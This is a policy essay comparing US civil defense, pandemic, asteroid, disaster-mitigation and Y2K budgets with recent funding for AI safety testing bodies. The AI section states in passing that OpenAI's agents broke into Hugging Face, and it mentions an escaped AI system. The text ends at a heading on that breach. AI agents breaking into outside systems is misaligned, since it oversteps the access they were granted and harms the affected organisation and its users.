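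None of these polls measured how much tax people would have been willing to pay. Household behavior gives a rough idea, and it wasn't encouraging for the program. After Kennedy spoke about the Berlin crisis in July 1961, worried families rushed to find out about private shelters, but few built one, and by early 1962 public concern had nearly returned to its earlier level. But a family shelter cost much more than a share of the federal program, which at its peak in fiscal 1962 cost about $1.40 per American.

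Opponents were few but influential, and peace and religious groups filled the hearings. Supporters had no comparable lobby, and even the civil defense program's backers at the Heritage Foundation admitted that it had no vocal constituency. Still, Congress didn't want to abolish the program. In May 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against removing the money meant specifically for nuclear attack preparedness.

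### Did belief in deterrence cause the cuts?

Congress cut Truman's civil defense requests by about 90 percent in 1951 and 1952, when the Soviet arsenal was still small and the doctrine of assured destruction was more than a decade from taking hold. The doctrine therefore can't have been the original cause of the cuts. Members may already have trusted in American retaliation, since Yoshpe notes that by the end of 1950 the country believed the best defense was a good offense. But the objections they raised were about cost, local responsibility and an agency that couldn't explain its plans.

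The doctrine of assured destruction also came too late to explain the steepest cut. In 1977 dollars, civil defense funding fell from $580 million in fiscal 1962 to $111 million in fiscal 1969, and 63 percent of that decline came in the first year. President Kennedy had just argued for civil defense as insurance in case deterrence failed. The end of the Berlin crisis explains the first-year drop better than any theory of nuclear strategy does.

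Afterward, presidents rather than Congress held down civil defense spending. Congress had given Truman a tenth of what he asked for and Kennedy 17 percent of his request for fiscal 1963. By fiscal 1969 it was granting 78 percent of the request, and by fiscal 1971 almost all of it, because presidents were asking for so little. For fiscal 1977 it gave the program more than the White House wanted. Two of the program's toughest opponents in Congress, Cannon and Thomas, died in 1964 and 1966, yet the requests kept shrinking.

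Belief in deterrence most plausibly mattered in this period, because the executive branch itself adopted assured destruction. Blanchard thinks the 1972 missile treaty was probably the deciding factor in Nixon's refusal to expand civil defense, since even a moderately effective program would have looked odd beside an agreement to stay vulnerable. His explanation of the refusal is plausible, but the treaty didn't cause a visible cut. The appropriation was $78.3 million for fiscal 1972 and $83.5 million for fiscal 1973, which was the same after inflation. Belief in deterrence seems to have kept an already small budget from growing.

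Johnson's years are harder to interpret. Blanchard attributes the decline partly to growing acceptance of assured destruction, but also to the cost of the Vietnam War, pressure to economize and weariness with the program's critics. In 1964 McNamara told Congress that fallout shelters could save more lives per dollar than further spending on nuclear forces or missile defense, but he then approved smaller and smaller civil defense budgets. Blanchard suspects that he insisted on shelters first because he knew Congress wouldn't build them, which gave him a reason to delay a missile defense system he didn't want. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* reports the opposite argument from later in the program's history, that civil defense made no sense without missile defense, so together the two arguments could block both programs.

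Belief in deterrence evidently did not control the civil defense budget, because officials' loss of faith in assured destruction brought little new money. Spending did not rise under Carter. Under Reagan it rose by several percent a year after inflation, but his own budget office then reversed the increase.

The other explanations have problems too. More powerful weapons made shelters look hopeless to many people, but real civil defense spending nearly doubled between fiscal 1953 and 1957, just as both superpowers were acquiring hydrogen bombs. Fallout strengthened the case for simple shelters, because it threatened people far from any target and a basement could protect them. In 1971 government auditors concluded that survival wasn't hopeless, even though the Soviet arsenal had grown much larger.

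Total cost is a better explanation, especially for the rejection of the Gaither plan. It also made Congress wary of small requests, because members feared that these would lead to a bill for tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Kennedy avoided this problem in 1961 by using existing buildings as shelters, and Congress funded his request.

Weak management did lasting damage to civil defense's reputation in Congress. The agency made its worst impression in its first hearings, and thirty years later Congress still had reasons to doubt FEMA. In 1985, Ferber told a House subcommittee that contractors were under investigation for their billing and that a training center had awarded 12 of 13 new contracts without competition. Competence seems to have helped, since Pittman won over a hostile House subcommittee, but it couldn't make up for a president who wouldn't endorse the shelter bill.

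Local resistance limited what civil defense achieved more than it limited appropriations. The federal government could offer states and cities matching funds but could not order them to prepare. In 1976, communities with 69 percent of the population had not reached the minimum level of readiness. This shortfall gave Congress another reason to think that more federal money would achieve little.

Belief in deterrence was therefore probably a contributing cause from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, mainly through the White House and the Pentagon. A brief crisis and the return to calm that followed account for the biggest rise and the biggest fall.

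### Swiss and Finnish shelters

Switzerland faced the same weapons but chose to build shelters. A 1963 law required owners to include them in new buildings or, in some cases, to pay toward public ones. Swiss shelters now have room for more than the country's entire population of about 9 million. Finland has long had a similar rule for larger buildings, and its roughly 50,000 shelters have space for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people.

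Neither country had nuclear weapons or belonged to a nuclear alliance during the Cold War, so neither could rely on its own threat of retaliation. This fits the idea that countries prepare less when they rely on deterrence, but Norway and the Soviet Union fit it less well. Norway belonged to NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons, and still built shelter places for roughly half of its people. The Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal and spent far more on civil defense than the United States did.

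How the Swiss and Finns paid for shelters may be at least as important. Builders include the shelter in the price of an apartment block, so the cost is spread over time and no committee has to approve it again every year. An American program had to get its funding past Albert Thomas each summer. The Swiss method also kept working when people were calm, whereas Kennedy's program depended on the fear people felt during one autumn.

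### What carries over to AI

The US Congress gave civil defense very little money, even though atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, the enemy was known, and presidents of both parties said the danger was real. An obvious threat may therefore not be enough to secure funding for preparedness. No AI system has yet caused a comparable disaster, so campaigners for AI preparedness start with a weaker case.

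Kennedy's success in 1961 suggests having a specific, fairly cheap plan ready when a focusing event occurs. For AI, officials could first find out which hospitals already have usable offline records and then fill the gaps, much as surveyors looked for existing basements before anyone built new shelters. They should also be able to justify the cost. By withdrawing his $100 million amendment for the government's AI testing center, Representative Obernolte avoided the mistake of the official who defended $250 million as a good first start. But the center will have to justify a figure before the next crisis.

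Very large spending estimates can undermine support for smaller programs. Caldwell's $300 billion figure did this to a modest shelter program. Jones's finding that it might be worth spending several percent of GDP on AI safety could do the same to a $20 million testing program, if opponents present it as the minimum that would make any difference.

The three arguments against shelters are mostly weaker when applied to AI. Deterrence does little to prevent accidents or loss of control, and Kennedy thought the risk of accidents justified insurance even against nuclear war. Preparedness can help with a cyberattack on fifty hospitals, even if it may be useless against an escaped superintelligence. The fear of destabilization applies mainly to hardening data centers.

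Civil defense provides little evidence about the effects of restraint by AI developers, because private companies didn't control nuclear weapons. The nearest parallel is the 1972 treaty, in which two governments limited themselves and one of them lost interest in protecting its people. This suggests a pledge by AI companies could harm preparedness more by reassuring the president than by reassuring voters. Public support might then hold steady in polls while the White House asked Congress for less money.

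## Budgets for pandemics, asteroids, disaster mitigation and the year 2000 bug

American preparedness for pandemics and asteroids has gone through long periods with very little money. Trust in deterrence may have limited civil defense in the late 1960s, but it can't explain these cases, because viruses and asteroids can't be deterred. Federal grants for reducing damage from natural disasters and the rush to fix computers before the year 2000 offer some evidence of what else affects funding.

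### Pandemics

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. In fiscal 2002, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave state and local health departments $940 million to prepare for attacks and outbreaks, many times what they had received before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes these Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants as a primary source of federal money for public health preparedness. A separate Hospital Preparedness Program funds preparedness in health care.

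By fiscal 2016, the state grants had fallen to $651 million and the hospital program to $255 million, from $515 million in fiscal 2004, according to Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. After inflation, the state grants had lost nearly half their value and the hospital program about 60 percent.

A bird flu scare brought in a lot of new money for pandemic preparedness in 2005 and 2006. By the end of 2005 the H5N1 strain had killed fewer than 100 people, none of them in the United States, but more than half of the known patients had died and scientists feared that the virus would start to spread easily between people. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion that November, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and another $2.3 billion the following June, or 86 percent of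 the request. The government's embarrassment over Hurricane Katrina, two months before the request, probably helped. These emergency appropriations paid for stockpiles and vaccine factories but did not raise the regular grants to the states.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion in emergency spending, nearly all of it to fight the outbreak and support people and businesses. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion, about 1.4 percent of that amount, over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. It sought at least $15 billion of this through the Build Back Better bill, which collapsed that December. The law that replaced the bill in August 2022 contained no such program. The president also requested $81.7 billion over five years in his fiscal 2023 budget, but Congress did not provide it.

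Most Americans in Gilens and colleagues' 2021 survey wanted to put prevention ahead of relief, so public indifference is a poor explanation for the proposal's failure. The proposal was one item in an enormous bill that also covered child care and climate policy and needed the vote of every Democratic senator. People could favor pandemic preparedness, as most did, without insisting that their senator put it ahead of the bill's other items.

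Health officials call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect, because funding surges after a frightening outbreak and falls as the fear fades. The name slightly overstates the neglect. The state grants never fell back to their level before the anthrax letters, and they have recovered somewhat, to $735 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). Matching the fiscal 2002 grants after inflation would take roughly $1.7 billion. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for the program, is asking for $1 billion, about 40 percent less than that.

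For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed ending the state grants, arguing that states could do such work better themselves, much the same objection that Congress made to Truman's shelters. Congress kept the money. Funding for fiscal 2027 is unsettled, and for now a continuing resolution keeps the grants at about last year's level. Senate appropriators released a health bill on November 16, according to Akin. The bill would provide $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for health, labor and education, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. At $735 million, the state grants would be about a third of 1 percent of that.

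A program can also lose capacity by losing staff, even when its appropriation holds steady. The CDC had 26.7 percent fewer staff in February 2026 than in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*.

### Asteroids

No major asteroid impact in modern times is known for certain to have killed anyone, and asteroid defense at first received little money, as one might expect. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. Congress set aside no money for the search, and for the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it, less than its headquarters employees spent on travel.

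Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, gives the figures for what happened next. Selected years appear below.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |

By fiscal 2024 the budget had grown to $296.7 million (NASA, 2025), about eighty times its 2009 level.

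The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013, probably did not cause the increase in NASA's budget for finding asteroids, though it may have made the increase easier to defend. The meteor was only 18 meters across, but it blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The following budget doubled the money for the search, but Dreier points out that the White House had already settled that request when the meteor arrived. His table also shows that Congress gave NASA exactly what it asked for in fiscal 2014, 2015 and 2016. If the explosion had frightened members of Congress, they would probably have added money of their own.

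Dreier thinks NASA's plans for astronauts mattered more. In 2009 a review panel called the agency's program to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested sending people to an asteroid on the way to other destinations. In its next budget request, NASA asked for five times as much money to look for asteroids, partly to find ones astronauts could visit. Most of the increase arrived a year late, possibly because Congress funded fiscal 2011 through continuing resolutions. The 2014 request came with a plan to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. That mission never flew, but the asteroid search kept its larger budget.

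The next budget jump came from DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. DART tested prevention, whereas the telescopes are a form of preparedness because they provide early warning. Congress began paying for DART two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier suspects that this had a lot to do with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the project and had no other planetary mission to lead after finishing a solar probe.

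Congress's 2005 target of finding 90 percent of large near-Earth objects by 2020 raised no money by itself for years, but it gave people a definite standard for criticizing NASA. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found 24 percent of these objects by 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025, half the target. In 2020 the Inspector General's office had urged NASA to request enough money to meet the target, and NASA agreed. NASA later committed to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that is due to launch by June 2028 and should reach the 90 percent mark within 10 to 12 years of launch. A 2022 law told NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it meets the target. The 2025 report contrasts the 90 percent goal with NASA's aim to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation,"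 which is too vague for anyone to show that NASA has missed it.

NASA has supported asteroid defense less reliably than the budget growth suggests. Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $142 million for fiscal 2022, but NASA did not let the project spend most of it, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor* by the Alliance for Space Development, which was lobbying for the telescope. NASA then proposed a two-year delay as the country's planetary scientists fully endorsed the mission, SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports. The replanning raised the mission's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025, NASA's planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant. NASA's Office of Inspector General attributes part of the problem to competition from higher-profile missions, such as returning rocks from Mars.

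Asteroid defense fared well when the White House proposed cutting the rest of NASA's science budget. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for science, and Congress enacted $7.25 billion. The request included $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than in fiscal 2024. Congress raised NEO Surveyor's share from the requested $266.3 million to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. One scientist told the Arizona Daily Star that her asteroid mission survived the year because it was useful for planetary defense.

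For fiscal 2027 the White House again proposed cutting NASA's science funding by about 46 percent. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that House appropriators would give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule. A Senate draft would provide $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Neither proposal has become law. The asteroid program also has organized supporters. According to the Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*, more than 20 organizations joined the space advocacy group in writing to appropriators this year, and the Society is bringing members to Washington in January.

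Planetary defense funding will be harder to sustain after the NEO Surveyor telescope launches. NASA's 2025 projections show it falling from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million in fiscal 2028, because most of the money is for building the telescope. A drop is natural when construction ends, and $81 million is still about twenty times the 2009 budget. But it would leave nothing for a new mission, which would need the kind of political support that DART and NEO Surveyor had.

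### Disaster mitigation

Disaster mitigation means work such as raising a road or enlarging a storm drain so that the next flood does less harm. FEMA's main recent mitigation program is Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, or BRIC, which began during President Trump's first term. A 2018 law lets the government set aside for mitigation up to 6 percent of what it expects to spend on certain kinds of aid after major disasters, so mitigation funding could grow along with relief without a fight over a separate appropriation each year. The 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion over five years. By mid-2025 FEMA had chosen nearly 2,000 projects to receive about $4.5 billion, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

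In April 2025 the acting head of FEMA canceled the BRIC grant program, calling it "wasteful and ineffective," according to FEDagent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*. If Healy and Malhotra's estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves $15 applied to BRIC, canceling it would be a very costly mistake, but their estimate comes from older programs and nobody has shown that BRIC's projects save as much per dollar.

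States sued FEMA on July 16, 2025, over BRIC, its pre-disaster mitigation program. On August 5, federal judge Richard Stearns barred the government from spending BRIC money on anything else, according to the timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *FEMA Disaster Mitigation Grants (Washington v. FEMA, D. Mass., 1:25-cv-12006)*. In December he ruled that FEMA had no authority to end a program Congress had funded, according to Stormwater's *Federal court blocks FEMA from ending BRIC pre-disaster mitigation program*. The government answered that it had never terminated BRIC, and accused the Biden administration of using it as a "green new deal slush fund," Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports.

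Three months after the ruling against FEMA, Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, found that the agency still had not reopened the fiscal 2024 competition and gave it 21 days to do so. He accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze explained some of the delay. On March 25, 2026, FEMA announced that it would take applications for up to $1 billion covering fiscal 2024 and 2025, with some new priorities, according to GlobeSt (2026). FEMA did not mention the ruling in its announcement. It said that a review had found the program too "focused on 'climate change'" under President Biden and that the administration would now run it responsibly, Dance (2026) reports in *FEMA to Relaunch Climate Resiliency Grants, Complying With Court Order*. The application period ran until July 23, more than fifteen months after the cancellation.

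BRIC's troubles don't fit the cycle of panic and neglect, since floods and fires had not become rarer or less frightening in April 2025. A new administration disliked what the previous one had done with the program. A law that set a minimum level of funding rescued it. Stearns had found that the law entitled the states to a certain amount each fiscal year, which gave them a claim to take to court. By the end, 22 states and the District of Columbia had joined the suit. A governor with dozens of partly planned drainage projects has good reason to fight for the money, even if voters never reward it.

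### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On January 1, 2000, such a program might read the year as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or stop working. At Congress's first hearing on the problem, on April 16, 1996, repairs were estimated to cost $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

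The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts federal spending on the year 2000 bug at about $8.5 billion. This included $3.35 billion in emergency money from Congress, of which $1.1 billion went to the Defense Department. The report also cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the whole country, or around $360 per American. Most of this work went into preventing failures, but the government and many companies also wrote backup plans and kept extra staff on duty the night the date changed. Emergency managers in all 50 states were also at work that night and in touch with FEMA.

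Money for year 2000 repairs came more easily than money for shelters, most likely because the deadline was fixed. Congress could put off civil defense requests until the next year, but the repairs had to be finished by January 1, 2000. The White House budget office told agencies to have their systems ready by March 31, 1999. Two weeks after that date, the Senate committee held a hearing on the agencies that had missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999). In the House, Representative Stephen Horn issued quarterly report cards on agencies' progress, which made it harder for officials to present slow work as adequate.

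Businesses paid for most of the year 2000 repairs because their own billing and payroll systems were at risk. Their cost estimates rose as they looked more closely, from $300 million to $900 million at AT&T and from $8 million to $30 million at McDonald's, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Commerce official Robert Shapiro credited competition for the effort, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). A bank that fixed its computers kept most of the benefit, so the public good problem that weakens most preparedness was much smaller.

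Companies were still afraid to tell each other what they had found out about the year 2000 bug, in case a mistaken statement led to a lawsuit. In October 1998 Congress limited their liability for statements about the bug made in good faith. Trade associations could then collect and share their members' results, and firms that started late copied the methods of those that had started early.

### The preparedness paradox

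The year 2000 bug caused few problems on January 1, 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies billed people twice, several places had trouble with 911 calls, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the money necessary, but many other people thought the $100 billion had been wasted.

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed, which makes the next year's budget hard to defend. People can also use the paradox to excuse a useless program, because no disaster follows when the danger was imaginary either. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the preparation worked or the money was wasted.

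The evidence is mixed. Critics could point out that countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person on the year 2000 bug than the United States and also had few serious failures. Experts also greatly overestimated one major risk. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines and equipment to fail. Tests near the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, or 100 failures in 10 million chips rather than 200,000 or more.

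The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem disputed the comparison with other countries. The United States had a quarter of the world's computers and more connections between them. Countries that began late could use American tools and experience, multinational companies had fixed their foreign offices, and some operators switched to manual control for the night of the changeover. Official reports were also incomplete. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordination center, although reliable news services had reported many there. These points are reasonable, although the committee had a stake in the answer because it had held 35 hearings urging people to make repairs. They are less convincing for small American businesses. In November 1999 the White House was still worried about hundreds of thousands that had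 done little, but no wave of failures followed among them. Many presumably ran newer and simpler software than a bank does.

Repairing the large old systems that handled payments was probably worth the money, since programmers could see the faulty dates in the code, but some of the spending on chips probably wasn't. Nobody seems to have divided the $100 billion between the two, so it is unclear whether the spending was worthwhile overall. Some of the money also went to things that organizations would have needed anyway. Many discovered that they had no accurate list of their computer systems, and the Commerce Department thought some of the spending brought forward later purchases.

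The chip tests suggest a way to weaken the paradox. They measured the danger in advance, so people could learn that one fear was overblown without waiting for January 1. Staff in a preparedness program can do something similar by writing down what they expect to go wrong without their work, then testing some systems they have not yet reached. Exercises can also give taxpayers some evidence that doesn't depend on a catastrophe. For example, a simulated attack might show that staff at a hospital with offline records can keep treating patients, while staff at a similar hospital without them cannot.

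### What the four budgets have in common

| | Recent harm | Deadline | Measurable target | Organized supporters | Did funding last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Severe | None | No single one | Health departments and campaigners | Partly; state grants worth less than half their 2002 value |
| Asteroids | Injuries abroad in 2013 | 2020, missed | 90% of large objects | Scientists, space groups, a Maryland laboratory | Yes so far; NASA projects a steep drop in 2028 |
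| BRIC | Every year | None | No single one | States and cities | Interrupted in 2025, restored by a court |
| Year 2000 bug | None | January 1, 2000 | Systems repaired and tested | Industry and congressional committees | Until the date passed |

The four programs in this table are too few to establish causes. There are almost as many possible explanations as cases, and four other programs might show a different pattern. Even the direction of cause is unclear. States defended BRIC because it was already paying for their projects, so funding created some of the support, just as support helped create funding.

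The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules than for proving them, because one exception is enough to disprove a rule. Recent deaths don't guarantee money for preparedness, since the post-COVID proposals didn't pass. Recent deaths aren't necessary either, because Congress paid for bird flu vaccines, asteroid telescopes and computer repairs before anyone in the country had died from those threats. A measurable target isn't sufficient, as NASA had one for five years but had less than $4 million a year to meet it.

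### Which features AI preparedness shares

AI preparedness resembles asteroid defense in 2005 more than it resembles the year 2000 effort in 1998. Experts describe a very large danger, no one has died in an AI catastrophe, and funding is small. CAISSI receives about one-thirtieth of what NASA spent on planetary defense in fiscal 2024. But astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits decades ahead. In early 2025 they estimated that a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and within weeks further observations reduced that estimate to almost zero. Nobody can make comparable calculations for an escaped AI system, so a budget request for AI has to rest on judgments that people can more easily dismiss.

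AI also lacks a fixed deadline like January 1, 2000. Forecasts of when AI systems will become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe differ by decades, and forecasters lose credibility when their dates pass without a disaster, much as the programmers did after the quiet New Year. Advocates would do better to set deadlines for preparations than to predict the date of the catastrophe. For instance, Congress could require 90 percent of large hospitals to show by 2030 that they can run for a week on offline records. An auditor could check progress every year, and a missed target would embarrass those responsible. It would be much harder to write a similar target for "managing AI risk."

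The year 2000 repairs also worked because owners were protecting their own systems. Hospital backups partly share this incentive, since a hospital that recovers quickly keeps its revenue, but testing a company's model for everybody else's benefit does not. The 1998 law on good-faith statements may be easier to copy. AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about a failure, and protection from some lawsuits could make them more willing to report one, though they would have to remain liable for the harm itself.

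AI preparedness has supporters, including OpenAI, but a company asking the government to fund the body that would inspect it carries less political weight than 22 states that already have projects. If some of the money went to states for drills and hospital networks, those states would have a reason to defend it after the next change of administration. Asteroid defense grew partly because it served astronauts and a laboratory in Maryland. Supporters of AI preparedness may similarly find it easier to fund defenses that somebody already wants for another purpose, such as protection from ordinary ransomware. But local needs could then absorb the money, as floods did with civil defense funds, leaving no sponsor for measures that help only against AI.

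## Government spending on AI preparedness since 2023

Congress doesn't fund AI preparedness as a single item, so the clearest budget record is for the federal testing center, now called CAISSI. Its appropriation has stayed at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, through a change of president, two name changes and the summer when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The American center's $10 million

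The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about half of 1 percent of the $1.85 billion fiscal 2026 budget of its parent agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

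For 2026, Congress allocated NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million for the center, according to the statement attached to the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and stay within its instructions, but not more.

Some accounts put the center's budget at about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reaches this figure by adding half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. It increases what the center can spend now, but it isn't evidence that Congress has become more willing to fund the center, which may have to repay the loan out of later budgets. According to the House Science Committee, Representative Zoe Lofgren offered an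 amendment on "reimbursement of loans" in June and then withdrew it. The amendment presumably concerned this loan.

The $10 million appropriation would support 25 specialists for a year if each cost $400,000 in salary, overhead and computing time. The government has to compete for these specialists with companies such as OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing on July 22 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government, and said that this "does require resources."

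### The $20 million ceiling

H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, would authorize $20 million a year, or $120 million over six years. Representative Jay Obernolte said he withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer gives another explanation: a House rule keeps a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for the center.

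Both explanations can be true. The details are uncertain, because Transformer also reports that the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, while the committee's record lists Obernolte's amendment as offered and withdrawn. But if the ceiling was binding, a better estimate of the center's needs would not have been enough to get it $100 million unless someone also persuaded the appropriations committee.

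The Science Committee expanded the center's research duties but did not increase its funding in the bill, although the committee's leaders from both parties wanted a larger sum. It adopted by voice vote an amendment from Representative George Whitesides that would have the center assess trends in autonomous AI research, and another that added research on how to explain what models do. Obernolte also proposed lifting the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew that amendment as well. Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, told colleagues he favored more than $20 million, according to Roll Call.

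### The bills for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration requested an extra $17 million for AI at NIST in fiscal 2027, partly to expand the center's work (NIST 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

House appropriators cut the laboratories slightly further, to $725.4 million, which the House Appropriations Committee Democrats describe as $119 million below the 2026 level. The bill, which the committee reported on May 15, includes $1 billion for NIST research, but $274.6 million of this is for community projects, which members of Congress request for particular places (House Appropriations Committee, *H.R. 8845*, 2026). Those projects would get 27 times the center's current allocation. Members can take credit for a new university laboratory more easily than for a model evaluation.

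The bill also includes $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, including those on advanced chips. Some of that work counts as prevention in the sense used here because it can keep dangerous computing power away from hostile groups. Congress is evidently willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in this area when the purpose is to control what other countries can buy.

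A draft prepared for the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated November 12. The summary in the accompanying statement presents AI research at NIST and other science agencies as a way to "enhance American competitiveness," alongside quantum computing and weather research. Neither chamber's bill is law, so any increase for the center in either bill is still a proposal.

| Step | Amount for the center | Status in late 2026 |
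|---|---|---|
| Appropriations for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million a year | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over two years | Supplements the 2026 appropriation |
| Stopgap for fiscal 2027 | Roughly the 2026 level | In force until December 11 |
| NIST's fiscal 2027 request | Part of an extra $17 million for AI | Requested |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 | Approved in committee |
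| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

Only the first and third rows are appropriations that Congress has enacted, and both keep the center at about the same level.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer gives the British institute almost six times the American center's funding. The difference probably comes from whether the loan is counted. The American center has $10 million without the loan and $15 million with it, so both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The ratio of eight is better for comparing what the two legislatures chose to spend, and the ratio of six is better for comparing what the two bodies can do this year.

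The gap is wider per person. Britain spends roughly $1.20 per resident on its institute, compared with 3 cents in the United States. Most of the companies tested by UK AISI are American, so British taxpayers are paying for warnings that also protect Americans.

Britain's higher spending appears to have given UK AISI more influence, as well as more than three times as many staff as the American center. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American center. This measure is imperfect because the American center may have reported problems privately. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that also supports AI safety work. Neither body can regulate companies, so legal authority can't explain the difference, but UK AISI's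 better funding and closer links with other agencies may.

The European Commission's AI Office, which the Commission says has over 125 staff, is harder to compare with the American and British bodies. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, a power neither of those bodies has, and it also promotes European AI. Counting its whole budget as preparedness would include a good deal of ordinary regulation and industrial policy.

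Canada's government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. That is less than its American counterpart gets, but about six times as much per resident. Because Canada committed the money for several years at once, the institute can hire staff without relying on stopgap funding that may soon expire.

### AI for science and private money

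Federal spending on AI for scientific discovery is much larger. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. That is 500 times the center's yearly allocation, though the commitments may cover several years and include money that agencies already had. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing and access to their models.

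Yet Congress has been reluctant to fund this program too. Both chambers rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, and a Senate draft recommends at most about $467.8 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. On the day Kratsios endorsed more money for the center, he also faced questions about research cuts. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that he told lawmakers total federal research funding would fall in 2027. General pressure on science budgets therefore explains part of the center's trouble, but not why it started so small.

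Private money could in principle fill the gap. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it said in *Built to benefit everyone* that its nonprofit foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," meaning protection for people and institutions as AI spreads. OpenAI didn't say how the money would be split between the two causes or when it would be spent. One percent of it, $250 million, would pay for the American center for 25 years.

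A foundation could fund offline records at hospitals about as well as a government could, but it is a worse substitute for official testing. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A foundation tied to OpenAI would be paying for judgments about OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. A foundation can also change its priorities without answering to voters, so a hospital that relied on its grants could lose its funding.

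### What the Hugging Face breach changed

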